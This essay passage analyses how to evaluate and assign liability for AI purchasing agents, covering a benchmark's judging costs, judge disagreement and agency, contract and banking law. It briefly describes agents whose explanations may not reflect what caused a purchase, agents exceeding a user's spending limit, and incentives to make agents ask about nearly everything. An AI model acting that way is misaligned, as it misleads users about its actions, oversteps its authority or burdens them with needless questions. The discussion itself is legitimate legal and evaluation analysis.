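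Good faith is the hardest part to apply to an AI agent. A court can question a merchant about motives, but an AI agent's explanation of a purchase may not describe what caused the purchase. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should hold AI systems to objective standards of behaviour because they have no intentions to examine. A tester could look for bias in the agent's behaviour. If one of the two coffee suppliers pays the developer a commission, the tester could switch the commission to the other supplier and see whether the agent's reading of "usual" switches too.

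Even a well-judged score based on the courts' standard would only show who was at fault for a misunderstanding, which is narrower than what most users want to know. Ireland and his partners acted properly, but Livingston still got a shipment he didn't want. An AI agent could likewise pass every time while often buying the wrong thing.

### Judges are slow and disagree

The first phase of PayBench would produce 2,250 runs. At five minutes per run, one judge would need 187.5 hours to assess them all, and three judges would need more than 560 hours combined. Writing a fixed key for the 50 scenarios would take 50 hours even at an hour each, and the author could reuse it for the next model with almost no extra work.

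A tester could reduce the work by sending a judge only the runs that don't match the key. If 80% matched, 450 runs would remain, which would take one judge 37.5 hours. The judge could then accept reasonable actions that the key counts as errors, but wouldn't see runs where the agent gave the expected answer for a bad reason, for example because it asks about every purchase.

Inconsistency is a more serious objection, because it affects the question the judge is there to settle. In the BNP case, the High Court judge thought the wording "clear enough" to show that BNP could pay early and claim the money back. The appeal court found the same wording obviously ambiguous. These were experienced judges who had heard full argument from both sides. Pochampally's three students agreed only moderately on much simpler cases, and there is no reason to expect that the word "reasonable" would make them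 agree more.

Judges who know that a purchase went wrong may also be more inclined to think the agent should have foreseen it. A tester can avoid this bias by hiding the outcome from the judge, but a court can't. A language model judge would solve the cost problem, but the four models that applied Amazon's return policy in *DRIP-R* each interpreted its vague clauses differently. The choice of judge would therefore affect the scores much as the choice of answer key does.

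### Who pays when the agent is software

Under the rule in *Ireland v Livingston*, a principal has to accept a human agent's purchase and bear any loss if the agent's reading of the order was fair; otherwise the loss can fall on the agent, as it did on BNP. An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so no court can make it pay.

The commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. An office whose AI agent orders $4,000 of coffee from the wrong supplier will therefore usually owe the supplier the money, since the supplier had no way of knowing what "usual" meant in the office's instructions.

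An exception is easier to justify when the seller should have noticed the mistake. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law published a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national laws. The Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under an optional provision, the other party cannot rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. This provision might cover an order for 4,000 coffee machines from a two-person office, but it would not cover an ordinary order placed with the wrong shop.

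The user may have a better chance of recovering the money through the bank. US rules on debit cards and electronic transfers protect consumers against unauthorised payments. This protection generally does not cover payments by someone the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The rules were written for relatives and employees, and it is uncertain how they apply to software that had permission to use the card but exceeded the user's spending limit.

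The user's remaining option is to claim against the company that provides the AI agent, arguing that the product was defective or the company was careless. The company's terms of service may limit such claims as far as consumer law allows. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems of authority and loyalty, but doubts that its usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on systems so fast and opaque.

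A court or legislature could treat the AI agent's provider as the law treats a human agent. The user would then bear the loss if the AI agent had acted on a fair reading of the order, and the provider would bear it if the ambiguity was obvious and the user was available to answer. This would give providers a good reason to build agents that notice unclear orders, but also a reason to make those agents ask about nearly everything, since a wrong purchase would cost the provider money while a needless question would only take up the user's time.
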